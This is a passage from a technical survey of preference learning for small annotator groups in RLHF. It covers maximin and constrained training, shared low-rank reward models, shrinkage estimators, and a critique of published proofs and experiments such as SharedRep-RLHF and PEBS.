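The proof wrongly drops the normalising sum for the Gibbs probabilities, which differs between groups and depends on their reward levels. It also wrongly replaces an average over the learned policy's responses with one over the group's own Gibbs distribution. The theorem uses the lemma to rule out picking the wrong group, so the stated sample size is unproven.

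The fourth power looks too pessimistic. It arises because Mukherjee and colleagues bound the divergence between the true and estimated Gibbs distributions by a multiple of the reward error. The first-order terms in that divergence cancel, so it is at most proportional to the square of the error. With this correction, the same argument would give 1/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors.

A direct calculation with group values also gives an inverse square. Suppose group B's true value is 0.3 and group C's is 0.2. With 900 comparisons from group B and 100 from group C, the developer will put them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. Cutting this to 2.5% takes about 670 comparisons from group C. If the gap is only 0.05, no number of comparisons from group C can bring the error rate down to 2.5%, because the uncertainty about group B is already too large.

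But a developer can get close to the best maximin welfare without identifying the worst-off group. When two groups are nearly tied, mistaking one for the other barely changes the minimum. If every group value is accurate to within e, so is the minimum, whatever the gap between the groups. This is why the maximin bound of Zhong and colleagues contains no term for the gap. The number of comparisons needed grows as the tolerated welfare loss shrinks, but it stays bounded as two groups approach a tie.

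### Maximin training in practice

The two best-known early methods date from 2024. One is MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest estimated group value minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If annotators have no group labels, it can first sort them into clusters. Latham and Moharrami list no finite-sample guarantee for it.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method in another film-review experiment with GPT-2, a small language model. This time the simulated majority cared only about brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For comparison, a policy they trained on the true scores reached 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority. The table shows the true scores that MaxMin-RLHF reached with estimated rewards.

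| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score | Majority's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.445 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.567 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.592 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.523 |

The minority's score falls as its share shrinks, as the theory suggests. Surprisingly, the majority scores lower than the minority in every row, even when it supplies 99% of the comparisons. If the two groups' scores are comparable, the lowest true score with a 1% minority is 0.445, compared with 0.808 for the policy trained on the true scores.

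Training may have kept optimizing a poor estimate of the minority's reward at the majority's expense. An error in one group's reward level could have had the same effect. Scarcity alone doesn't explain all of the majority's loss, because the majority's score drops again when the minority's share rises from 10% to 20%.

The pattern was less regular in a further experiment on school mathematics problems. The minority, which preferred detailed step-by-step explanations, scored 0.239 at a 1% share, 0.137 at 5%, 0.194 at 10%, 0.317 at 15% and 0.296 at 20%. These scores were all below the 0.415 it got from training on the true scores, but they don't support a precise relationship between the minority's score and its number of comparisons.

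The other early method, *Group Robust Preference Optimization* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It shifts weight towards the groups whose choices the model currently predicts worst. This avoids comparing reward levels, but it equalises prediction loss rather than welfare.

The group with the highest loss may not be the group the policy serves worst. If the members of one group choose between two responses at random, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 on their choices. If another group picks the better response 88% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.37. A rule that always gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss could therefore keep prioritising a nearly indifferent group, while giving too little weight to one with strong preferences that the policy serves badly.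 A small group's measured loss is also noisy, because it is averaged over few comparisons.

### A minimum value as a constraint

A developer can also fix a minimum value for one group in advance and do as well as possible for everyone else. Latham and Moharrami study this version by maximising a target population's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, while requiring a protected group's value to be at least J_min. The developer then doesn't have to identify the worst-off group, but J_min has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point of the protected group's rewards.

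The multiplier λ also measures this sensitivity to the protected group's value. It is the welfare the target population loses for each unit by which the developer raises the minimum, J_min. If the policy would meet the minimum without the constraint, λ is zero and errors in the protected group's reward do not reduce the target population's welfare. If the minimum is barely attainable, λ can be very large.

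Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the largest errors in the estimated rewards of the target population and the protected group, and let R be an upper limit on the multiplier. Latham and Moharrami prove that the target population loses at most

min(2ε₁, ε₁²/(2η)) + R·ε₂

where η is the strength of the penalty. With ε₁ = 0.02, ε₂ = 0.2, η = 0.3 and R = 1, the first term is 0.0007 and the second is 0.2. Almost all of the possible loss comes from the protected group's reward. The squared term arises because, near the best penalised policy, small changes in the policy hardly affect the target population's score.

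The protected group can also fall below the promised minimum, J_min, by as much as ε₂ plus a numerical error that shrinks as the algorithm runs. If J_min is 0.3 and ε₂ is 0.2, the group's true value could be as low as about 0.1. A more cautious version of the algorithm raises the required estimate to J_min + ε₂, or 0.5, which guarantees the minimum as long as the error limits hold.

Because of this caution, the algorithm may stop without returning a policy if it finds none it can certify. It is sure to find one if some policy gives the group a true value above J_min + 2ε₂, which is 0.7 here. For a group with an error limit of 0.067, a true value of 0.43 would be enough. Scarce data can therefore make a modest minimum impossible to certify even when many policies would meet it.

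In Latham and Moharrami's theorems, both populations label the same N response pairs, so the protected group is not short of data. If that group labelled fewer pairs, ε₂ would depend on the number it labelled. Their experiment doesn't test scarcity either. It uses about 74,000 comparisons, each labelled separately for safety and helpfulness, and helpfulness stands in for the protected group. The learned policy scored −0.629 on helpfulness in the test data, just above the required −0.647, but both figures come from the fitted reward, not from a new human evaluation.

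## Can comparisons from other groups replace the missing ones?

Other groups' comparisons can replace some of the missing ones. They can show which features of a response people care about, but not how much a particular small group cares about each. A shared representation separates these two questions by using a small set of features common to all groups, with separate weights for each group.

### One matrix for everyone, a few weights for each group

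Zhong and colleagues write the feature weights of group m as

θ_m = U·α_m

U is a matrix with d rows and r columns that condenses the d original features into r features shared by every group. Each group m has its own α_m, a list of r weights on those shared features. The developer fits U and all the α_m together, choosing the values that make everyone's recorded choices most probable. If d is 4,096 and r is 5, then once U is known, the developer has to estimate only 5 weights for a group instead of 4,096.

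Suppose there are only two original features, length and formality, and every large group's weight on formality is exactly half its weight on length. Some groups like both features and others dislike both. One shared feature then describes all these groups, with a single weight for each. If group C has compared long responses with short ones but never formal with casual ones, its comparisons on length also determine its weight on formality.

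This works only if group C trades off length against formality as the other groups do. If its members like long, casual responses, the model will get their taste for formality wrong, and more comparisons from the large groups won't correct the error.

A joint fit is also likely to lose preferences that only a small group has. If r is too small to describe every group exactly, the best fit keeps the features that explain the most recorded choices. Group C supplied 1% of the comparisons in the running example, so a feature that matters only to group C improves the overall fit very little. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change this.

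### What additional groups can reduce

Theorem 3.3 of Zhong and colleagues bounds the error for every group at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error in each group's estimated weights is at most a constant times

( r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ) ) / n

where M is the number of groups, n is the number of comparisons from each, and log is the natural logarithm. The error is measured, as before, on pairs like those the group has judged. Fitting each group separately gives a squared error of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, so the shared representation replaces d with r² + d·r²·log d/M.

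Only the term divided by M falls as groups are added. This term comes from learning the matrix U, and it falls because every group's comparisons help estimate U's d·r entries.

The r² term does not shrink as the number of groups grows. Part of it is the error from estimating the group's own weights, which is (r + log(1/δ))/n in the proof once U is known. The rest comes from error in U, which remains because each new group adds r unknown weights along with its comparisons. The guarantee also has to hold for every group, not just on average, which adds a further factor of r. The proof's bound on the squared error averaged over groups is smaller, of order (r + d·r·log d/M)/n.

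Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on suboptimality, proportional to √(r/n). Their proof gives every group an identical copy of one dataset, so the developer sees only n distinct comparisons, and the proof doesn't show what independent comparisons from other groups could add. But even if the developer knew U and every other group's weights exactly, it would still have to estimate the last group's r weights from that group's own comparisons. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues then applies with r in place of d. Under maximin, the loss reduces welfare directly if this group is the worst off.

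In the running example with 10 features, group C's typical error in a reward gap was 0.63. If two shared features described all three groups, and the developer knew those features exactly, the same approximation would put the error at √(4 × 2/100), or 0.28. Without sharing, group C would need 500 comparisons to reach the same error.

The gain still leaves large errors for the smallest groups in real data. Under the earlier assumptions, PRISM's eight Indigenous participants supplied the equivalent of about 33 independent comparisons. Even with five perfectly known shared features, the group's typical error would be roughly 0.78, enough to make a tie look like a 69% preference.

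### How many groups it takes

If the hidden constants are equal and the terms in δ are ignored, the shared bound beats the separate one when

M > r²·log d · d/(d − r²)

When d is much larger than r², this is about r²·log d. For d = 4,096 and r = 5, the break-even point is roughly 209 groups. The constants could make that figure much larger or smaller.

Counting free parameters gives a more optimistic estimate. Separate rewards have d parameters per group, while a shared representation has r(d + M − r) in total. In large samples, the average squared error is roughly proportional to the number of parameters per group. The table compares the two calculations for d = 4,096 and r = 5, assuming equal amounts of data from each group. A value below 1 means that sharing reduces the error.

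| Number of groups | Error relative to separate rewards, from the bound | Error relative to separate rewards, from the parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| 209 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Sharing features doesn't help five groups by either calculation. Any five weight vectors fit into a five-dimensional space, so assuming five shared features doesn't restrict them, and the joint fit gives the same rewards as five separate fits. Sharing probably helps with 20 or 100 groups, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

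The theorem also requires every group to supply many more than d + log(M/δ) comparisons, and this requirement matters more for small groups. The proof works only if each group's own comparisons test all the original features about equally well. With 4,096 features, group C's 100 comparisons are far too few. Even one comparison per feature from each of 209 groups would total about 856,000, more than three times the number of choices in Community Alignment. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only for groups that could already learn a rough reward from their own data.

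The theorem also does not account for the extra data from large groups. When group sizes differ, n is the size of the smallest group, so adding a million comparisons from group A would leave group C's bound unchanged. But those comparisons should help to estimate U, and a sharper theorem would count them separately from group C's own.

Finally, Zhong and colleagues assume that the groups vary enough in their weights to reveal every shared feature. This assumption fails if a feature matters to only one group among many. The proven bound on the error in U then stops falling as more groups join, because the other groups' choices carry no information about that feature. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that sharing helps a small group with a preference of its own.

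### A simulation with 24 groups

Zhong and colleagues tested joint fitting on artificial data with three prompts, nine possible responses to each, 24 original features and three shared ones. They divided 24 groups into three clusters of eight with different preferences. In each cluster, four groups supplied n comparisons and the other four supplied 2n. Every group compared eight of the responses with the ninth for each prompt. The researchers varied n from 150 to 3,000 and repeated each setting 100 times.

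The researchers compared a pessimistic Nash policy based on the joint fit with three alternatives. The first fitted a separate reward to each group. The second fitted a single reward to all the comparisons pooled together, so groups with 2n comparisons counted twice as much. The third also pooled the data but gave every group equal total weight. They used each method to choose from all 729 deterministic policies, then scored the chosen policy with the groups' true rewards.

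The joint fit lost less Nash welfare than all three alternatives at every sample size. Separate rewards improved as n grew but still lost more than the joint fit. The loss stayed substantial for both pooled rewards, even the one that weighted the groups equally, so correcting for group size did not make up for discarding the labels. The jointly fitted policy also did better than the first pooled one on utilitarian and maximin welfare, although it was optimized for Nash welfare.

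These results suggest that the theorem understates the benefit of sharing. With d = 24 and r = 3, the theorem's break-even point is about 46 groups, but the simulation had only 24. The parameter count fits the results better, since it predicts that sharing gives about half the error of separate rewards.

However, the conditions were favourable. The true rewards followed three shared features exactly, and each cluster contained eight groups, so no group was alone in its preferences. The largest groups supplied only twice as many comparisons as the smallest, whereas PRISM has 121 times as many white participants as Indigenous ones. Even at n = 150, each group had about six comparisons per feature.

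### Does every group's error shrink with the total data?

Mukherjee and colleagues make a much stronger claim for their own version, SharedRep-RLHF. In it, the shared matrix has K columns, and a group's weights on them are non-negative and add up to 1. Each column is like a prototype reward, and each group's reward is a mixture of the prototypes. Their Lemma 3.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's error is at most

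C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N) + λB² )

This has the same form as the bound for a single group, but N is the total number of comparisons across all groups, and the norm uses the covariance of all those comparisons. The group's own number of comparisons does not appear, so if the lemma were true, a group with 100 comparisons in a dataset of a million would have the same guarantee as a group with 900,000.

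The bound is false for a group with no comparisons. Suppose length is the only feature, the two responses in every comparison differ in length by one unit, and there are two prototypes, with weights of +1 and −1 on length. Group A matches the first prototype and supplies all N comparisons. Group C supplies none and could match either prototype. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate of group C's weight is off by at least 1 in one of them. Yet if λ = 1/N, a value Mukherjee and colleagues use, the bound goes to zero as N grows.

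The lemma still fails if group C has one comparison. With a reward gap of 1, group C's annotator picks the worse response 27% of the time. Whatever method the developer uses, the estimate is off by at least 1 with a probability of 27% or more for at least one of the true weights +1 and −1. This bound holds even if group A's comparisons reveal both prototypes perfectly.

The mistake is in Appendix B. The proof sums a noise term for each comparison, multiplied by the error vector of the group that made the comparison. It then moves this vector outside the sum over groups, as if every group had the same one. This step would be valid if all groups shared one reward, but group labels would then be unnecessary.

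A corrected argument can bound a weighted average of the groups' squared errors, where each group's weight is its share of the comparisons. Group C has 1% of the comparisons in the running example, so its squared error could be up to 100 times that average. The resulting bound for group C therefore again depends on its own number of comparisons.

The version that Mukherjee and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 repeats the bound as Lemma 2. The counterexample applies there too, because it contradicts the bound itself and not just the proof. The sample size for identifying the worst-off group also depends on this lemma.

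According to another theorem in both versions, SharedRep-RLHF has lower suboptimality than separate rewards once N is large enough. The theorem assumes that every permitted reward model gives clearly different rewards to all the responses to at least one prompt, and the guaranteed advantage is proportional to the smallest such difference. But the permitted models include one whose weights are all zero, which gives every response the same reward. The smallest difference is therefore zero, so the theorem guarantees no advantage.

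### Experiments with two synthetic groups

The method could still work in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on three tasks against MaxMin-RLHF, which has the same maximin objective but fits each group's rewards separately. They created synthetic groups by splitting a dataset at random into a majority and a minority, then gave each group a scoring formula and labelled the higher-scoring response in every pair as preferred.

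The first task was the GPT-2 film-review experiment, which used IMDb reviews. The majority wanted brevity, and the minority mostly wanted positive sentiment. The second was the experiment on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score in that experiment, and the other 80% was brevity for the majority and step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table gives the minority's results. The win rate is the percentage of responses that scored higher than one from a policy trained on the true scores.

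| Task | Minority's share | Score, separate rewards | Score, SharedRep | Win rate, separate rewards | Win rate, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| IMDb | 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| IMDb | 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| IMDb | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 24.0% | 31.5% |
| GSM8K | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| GSM8K | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
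| GSM8K | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| GSM8K | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| GSM8K | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

On IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF gave the minority a higher score than separate rewards did at every minority share, with the largest gain at 1%. The majority's score rose even more, from 0.445 to 0.693 at a 1% minority share and from 0.523 to 0.750 at 20%. Because the majority had scored lower than the minority under separate rewards, the lower of the two groups' scores rose from 0.445 to 0.687 at the 1% share.

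The majority's win rate moved the other way in three of the four settings. At a 5% minority share, it fell from 34% to 15%, while the majority's average score rose from 0.567 to 0.670. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a higher majority win rate may reflect a bias towards the majority. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the majority's lower average score under separate rewards. More likely, separate rewards produced some very poor responses, which lower an average more than a win rate.

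On GSM8K, sharing helped the minority at shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, but separate rewards did better at 15% and 20%. The minority may have had enough data of its own by then, but its score under SharedRep-RLHF fell from 0.310 at a 1% share to 0.270 at 20%, when more data should have raised it. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the better minority scores at 15% and 20% to a sacrifice by the majority. The majority did score lower with separate rewards at 20% (0.522, against 0.599 with SharedRep-RLHF), but at 15% it scored slightly higher with them (0.538 against 0.530), which doesn't fit that explanation.

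The third task used 10,000 prompts from the HH dataset and a small chat model, TinyLlama. The minority valued only helpfulness, while the majority's score was 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness. The majority was worse off, so it was the group maximin should have protected. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF instead raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 and lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. At 10%, the majority's score fell from −0.221 to −0.244, a difference small enough to be noise. Win rates changed by no more than two percentage points.

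The statistical theory can't explain the gains on the first two tasks. Each experiment had two groups, and the reported results used K = 2 for IMDb and HH and K = 16 for GSM8K. Two or more shared columns can reproduce any two weight vectors, so with fixed features and complete training, the joint fit would give the same rewards as two separate fits. The gains must come from something else, perhaps the extra layer's effect on the course of training, or adjustments to the underlying network that draw on both groups' data. An experiment with many groups and a small K would test the theory more directly.

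The choice of K may also favour the method slightly. Mukherjee and colleagues tried several values on each task before choosing the ones they reported. On IMDb, K = 32 gave the largest gain in the minority's score, but they chose K = 2 because it balanced the two groups better. MaxMin-RLHF has no corresponding setting to tune.

### From groups to individual users

Personalisation researchers use the same idea but treat each user as a separate source of preferences. They usually aim to give different users different responses, while Zhong and colleagues look for one policy for everyone. The statistical problem is similar, since both involve learning many rewards with little data for each, and the number of users can easily exceed the break-even number of groups.

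Zhong and colleagues place three such works close to their own. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a common representation for personalised rewards, sorting users into clusters, and combining users' rewards or preferences into a collective choice. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on low-rank adaptation, a standard way to fine-tune a large network efficiently by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction, written as the product of two thin matrices. Sharing part of that correction lets each user's reward model benefit from other users' data.

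Having many users is not enough if each makes few comparisons. PRISM has 1,500 participants, well over 209, but the median participant made 19 comparisons, far fewer than the thousands that Theorem 3.3 would require with 4,096 features. Even if the developer knew five shared features exactly, the typical error in a reward gap would be about 1.0 for a participant with 19 comparisons and about 0.55 for the median annotator in Community Alignment, who made 67.

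In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2026) let preferences vary with a user's context instead of assigning each user to a predefined group. Their model uses a low-rank matrix to represent how that context interacts with features of the prompt and response. They also study what happens when the training data differ from the data the system receives later.

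A model of this kind can predict a reward for people who supplied no comparisons, using their recorded characteristics and what it learned from other people. But the counterexample with group C still applies. If the recorded characteristics leave out whatever makes the group's preferences different, the prediction will be wrong, and only comparisons from that group can reveal the error.

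## When does pulling a small group toward the average help it?

Pulling a small group's estimate toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage, helps if the group resembles the others and hurts otherwise. Shrinkage replaces the group's estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the average across groups. A shared representation uses only the relevant features from other groups, while shrinkage also uses their answers.

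### The weight on the group's own data

Suppose a developer is estimating the value of one policy to each of many groups. The true group values vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and both numbers are known for now. A group with n comparisons yields an estimate y with standard error σ/√n. The shrunken estimate is

w·y + (1 − w)·μ

where w is between 0 and 1. Noise in y adds w²σ²/n to the mean squared error. The pull toward μ adds a bias, whose square averages (1 − w)²τ² across groups. The sum is smallest when

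w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

A group therefore keeps most of its own estimate if it has plenty of data or if groups differ a lot.

Take group C with n = 100 and σ = 1, which gives the standard error of 0.1 used earlier, and suppose τ = 0.05. Then w = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. Averaged over groups like C, the mean squared error falls from 0.010 to 0.002. Without shrinkage, the same accuracy would require 500 comparisons.

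For a group whose true value differs from the average by Δ, the error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²Δ². If Δ is 0.2, the error is 0.026, or 2.6 times the error of the group's own estimate. The table shows the same calculation for larger groups.

| Comparisons | Weight on own estimate | Squared error, own estimate | Squared error after shrinkage, average group | Squared error after shrinkage, group 0.2 from the average |
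|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0260 |
| 900 | 0.69 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 | 0.0043 |
| 9,000 | 0.96 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | 0.00017 |

Shrinkage helps a group whenever Δ² is less than σ²/n + 2τ². For group C, the break-even distance from the average is about 0.12. If the true values followed a normal distribution, only 1.4% of groups would be further away than that, and only one in 16,000 would be at least 0.2 away. Serious harm is therefore likely only if the developer has underestimated τ, or if most groups agree and a few differ greatly, which could easily be the case in preference data.

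### Stein's guarantee covers the total

Shrinkage became famous because of a result that needs no assumption about how the true values are distributed. Morris and Lysy (2012) recount in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* that Charles Stein showed in 1955 that estimating three or more averages separately is never the best way to minimise their total squared error. If the errors are normal with equal variance, the James–Stein estimator, which he later published with Willard James, has a lower expected total squared error than separate estimation, whatever the true averages are.

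Morris and Lysy apply the formula to ten New York hospitals, using an index of success in heart bypass surgery. They scaled the index so that the state average was 0 and each hospital's error variance was 1. The formula moved every hospital's score 69% of the way to the state average, so the best score fell from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total squared error fell from 10 to 4.5.

The gains were uneven. With a closely related Bayesian estimator, the two most extreme hospitals had estimated squared errors of 1.80 and 1.63, compared with 1.00 without shrinkage. The estimated errors for the other eight were all below 0.4. These figures are noisy (some are negative), but the pattern fits the theory, since James–Stein offsets larger errors for some units with smaller errors for others.

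The guarantee also requires every group's error to count about equally. Morris and Lysy note that it fails when the errors are weighted too unequally, and maximin puts all the weight on the worst-off group. For a single group, no estimator can do at least as well as the group's own estimate at every possible true value and better at some.

When sample sizes are unequal, an estimator must shrink the noisiest groups less than the others to keep a guarantee that holds for all possible true values. The formula for w recommends the opposite. Practical methods give up that guarantee and assume that the groups' true values come from a common distribution. In the full set of 31 hospitals, this approach moved the smallest one 93% of the way to the average, from −2.07 to −0.15. Three of its 67 patients had died, too few deaths to tell poor care from bad luck.

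### Losing sight of the worst-off group

Shrinkage can hide the group that a maximin objective is meant to protect. Suppose the average is 0.5, group B has a true value of 0.4 and 900 comparisons, and group C has a true value of 0.3 and 100 comparisons, as before. When the groups are estimated separately, C ranks below B 83% of the time, as in the earlier example with the same gap. After shrinkage with τ = 0.05, this falls to 17%, because C's estimate centres on 0.46 and B's on 0.43. If both groups had the same number of comparisons, shrinkage would leave their order unchanged.

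Using the lowest plausible value doesn't solve the problem if that value is based on the shrunken estimate's margin of error. The formula implies a standard error of 0.045 for group C, so the lowest plausible value is typically about 0.37, well above the true 0.3. For a group this far from the average, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value less than 0.1% of the time. Morris and Lysy report coverage of at least 94.5% for a Bayesian version with 4, 10 or 20 groups, but that figure is an average over groups drawn from the assumed distribution.

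Still, the separate estimates can also mislead a maximin objective. If group C's true value is 0.5, its separate estimate will fall below 0.4 about 16% of the time, and the developer may make other groups worse off to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Shrinkage nearly eliminates these false alarms. If the normal model holds and there are 20 groups of 100 comparisons each, shrinkage reduces the average squared error even for the group with the lowest true value, from about 0.010 to 0.006. But it also overstates that group's value by about 0.075 on average, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a maximin objective because it can hide how badly the worst-off group is doing.

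### Estimating the spread between groups

In practice, the developer has to estimate τ from the same data. The simplest method takes the variance of the groups' estimates and subtracts the average squared standard error, since noise alone would produce that much variation. If the result is negative, the developer sets τ² to zero. The weight w is then also zero, so the method ignores each group's own comparisons.

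With few groups, this happens often. The table assumes 100 comparisons per group, normal errors and a true τ of 0.05.

| Number of groups | Chance that the estimate of τ² is zero | Standard error of the estimate before truncation, as a multiple of the true τ² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 29% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.2 |

The running example has only three groups, with estimated values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The simple method gives τ = 0.30, which would put 90% of the weight on group C's own estimate. However, a rough 95% interval for τ runs from 0.15 to 1.9. When the developer also estimates the average, the James–Stein shrinkage factor is proportional to the number of groups minus three, so the formula does no shrinking here.

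Shrinking whole sets of reward weights toward the average takes even more groups. *Estimation of multiple mean vectors in high dimension* (2024) cites a result by Bradley Efron and Carl Morris that a multidimensional James–Stein estimator approaches the best possible average error when the groups greatly outnumber the dimensions. A few dozen demographic groups would not meet that condition with thousands of features.

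A hierarchical Bayesian model averages over plausible values of τ instead of relying on one estimate. For the ten hospitals, a flat prior on the variance between hospitals reduced the shrinkage from 69% to 57%. With three groups, however, the result depends heavily on the prior.

Whether pulling helps also depends on the target. In the running example, weighting groups by the precision of their estimates changes the target from the equal-weight mean of 0.533 to the comparison-weighted mean of 0.776. This pulls group C toward the majority, even though the developer fitted the groups separately.

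### Shrinking toward a better prediction

Official statisticians face the same shortage of data when a national survey reaches only a handful of people in one district, as it may. In small-area estimation, they predict the district's figure from characteristics such as age and income, then shrink the district's survey estimate toward that prediction instead of the national average.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a method for analyzing opinion surveys. The regression estimates how answers vary with characteristics such as age and ethnicity, and pulls the estimates for categories with little data toward the average. Poststratification then averages the predictions, weighted by census counts, so that the result reflects the population rather than the sample.

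Pulling group C's estimate toward a good prediction, instead of toward the average, can turn the harm into a benefit. Suppose group C's true value is 0.2 below the average, and a regression predicts that it will be 0.1 below. If w is still 0.2, the squared error falls from 0.026 to 0.007, which is below the 0.010 from using the group's own data alone. But if the regression predicts that group C will be 0.1 above the average, the error rises to 0.058.

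Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used these methods to rank 28 language models. Their 23,404 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States each talked to two models side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. The statistical model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, estimates each language model's overall skill, plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. It learns a separate τ for each of these characteristics, with a prior that favours small differences.

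A language model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

The study didn't test severe scarcity, because Petrova and colleagues recruited balanced samples with at least 1,848 comparisons for each of 22 demographic categories. The adjustments are also additive, so the model has no term for a preference that older Black conservatives might share but that is unusual among older people, Black people and conservatives in general. The census weights give a group with 1% of the population about 1% of the influence on the overall ranking. That suits a population average, but maximin would need the separate group estimates.

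### What shrinkage has achieved on preference data

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement between annotators, finds that the field has moved from separate fits to this kind of compromise, known as partial pooling. It calls partial pooling the most successful approach. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), for example, uses a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each annotator to reduce overfitting to clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare.

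*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, 2026) describes a method that shares information between groups without forcing each group to rank every pair of items. The method predicted held-back data better than existing approaches in tests that included pairwise judgements of sounds. It could still predict worse for a distinctive group, even if it predicts better on average.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) provides the most detailed test, though for individuals rather than groups. PRISM's participants rated responses from 0 to 100, a scale that people use differently. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 participants to convert the model's scores into that person's ratings. The method shrinks each line's slope and offset toward the average.

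On held-out ratings, the typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with separate lines, and 23.33 with separate lines shrunk toward the average. The error with shrunken lines was 8.6% lower than with one common line, but most of that gain came from fitting separate lines. Shrinking them reduced the error by only a further 1.7%.

Shrinkage had a larger advantage when people supplied few ratings. Shrunken lines beat the common line once each person gave at least 5 ratings, while separate lines only matched it at 20. But at about 3 ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common line. Error in estimating τ does not explain this result, because there were so many participants. In a simulation based on PRISM, that error raised the squared error by only about 0.2%.

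Raj reports that the method helped 71.9% of participants and hurt 28.1%, and recommends auditing minority raters separately when unusual preferences matter for the decision.

Most of these gains would not carry over to pairwise comparisons. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, but an offset is a rating level, which cannot be inferred from comparisons. A line with a positive slope also keeps responses in the same order, so accuracy in predicting which of two responses a person preferred stayed at 68.3%.

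The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs improved by 5.7%, mainly for a minority of participants. Raj links the improvement to these participants' unusual offsets, but offsets don't affect comparisons, so it must come from the slopes. On MultiPref, a dataset of five-point preference judgements, the improvement was 0.5%, although the theory predicted 18%.

Demographic predictors would have helped little in this experiment. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. By contrast, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that demographics and cultural background improve predictions of safety ratings after allowing for differences between individual raters and items. The two results are compatible, because people's backgrounds may be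 related to their views on safety but have little to do with how they use a rating scale. A developer should therefore test predictors on the specific preference they want to predict.

### Limiting the harm

A developer can also cap how far shrinkage moves a group's estimate. Efron and Morris proposed limited-translation estimators, which apply such a cap, because James–Stein has no guarantees for individual groups and does much worse than separate estimates for groups far from the rest, as *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) explains.

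Suppose the developer lets group C's estimate move by at most one standard error, or 0.1. If the group's true value is 0.2 from the average, this cap lowers the squared error from 0.026 to 0.015. The error cannot exceed 0.020, however unusual the group is. The average error rises from 0.0020 to 0.0029, but that is still far below the 0.010 without shrinkage, so the capped method keeps most of the benefit for typical groups.

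A tighter cap protects distinctive groups better but helps typical ones less. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) compares several capped estimators. With a cap of about half a standard error, the Efron–Morris estimator reduces the squared error by 58% when the true value equals the target, and never increases it by more than about 25%.

The most direct safeguard is to check the shrunken estimate against held-out data from the group, but small groups rarely have enough data for this. If group C's true value is 0.3 and the shrunken estimate is 0.46, the developer would need about 300 fresh comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. The group originally supplied only 100. Combining all 400 would give the group's own estimate a squared error of 0.0025, and the developer would have much less need for shrinkage.

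### Treating minority preferences as noise

Shrinkage reduces the influence of a small group's data because those data are noisy. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce the influence of labels that conflict with the majority's. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They apply it to image generators.

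Zhang and colleagues count both mistakes and sincere but unusual preferences as minority labels. In one of their examples, 18 of 25 people preferred one image and 7 preferred the other. Their stated aim is to learn the majority's preferences better while suppressing the effect of minority labels.

The method checks each label against the predictions of several versions of the model from different stages of training. A comparison gets a high score u if these versions disagree with the label and their predictions differ from one another. Its weight in training is 1/(1 + k·u). With k = 10, the value used for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, a score of 0.1 halves a comparison's weight.

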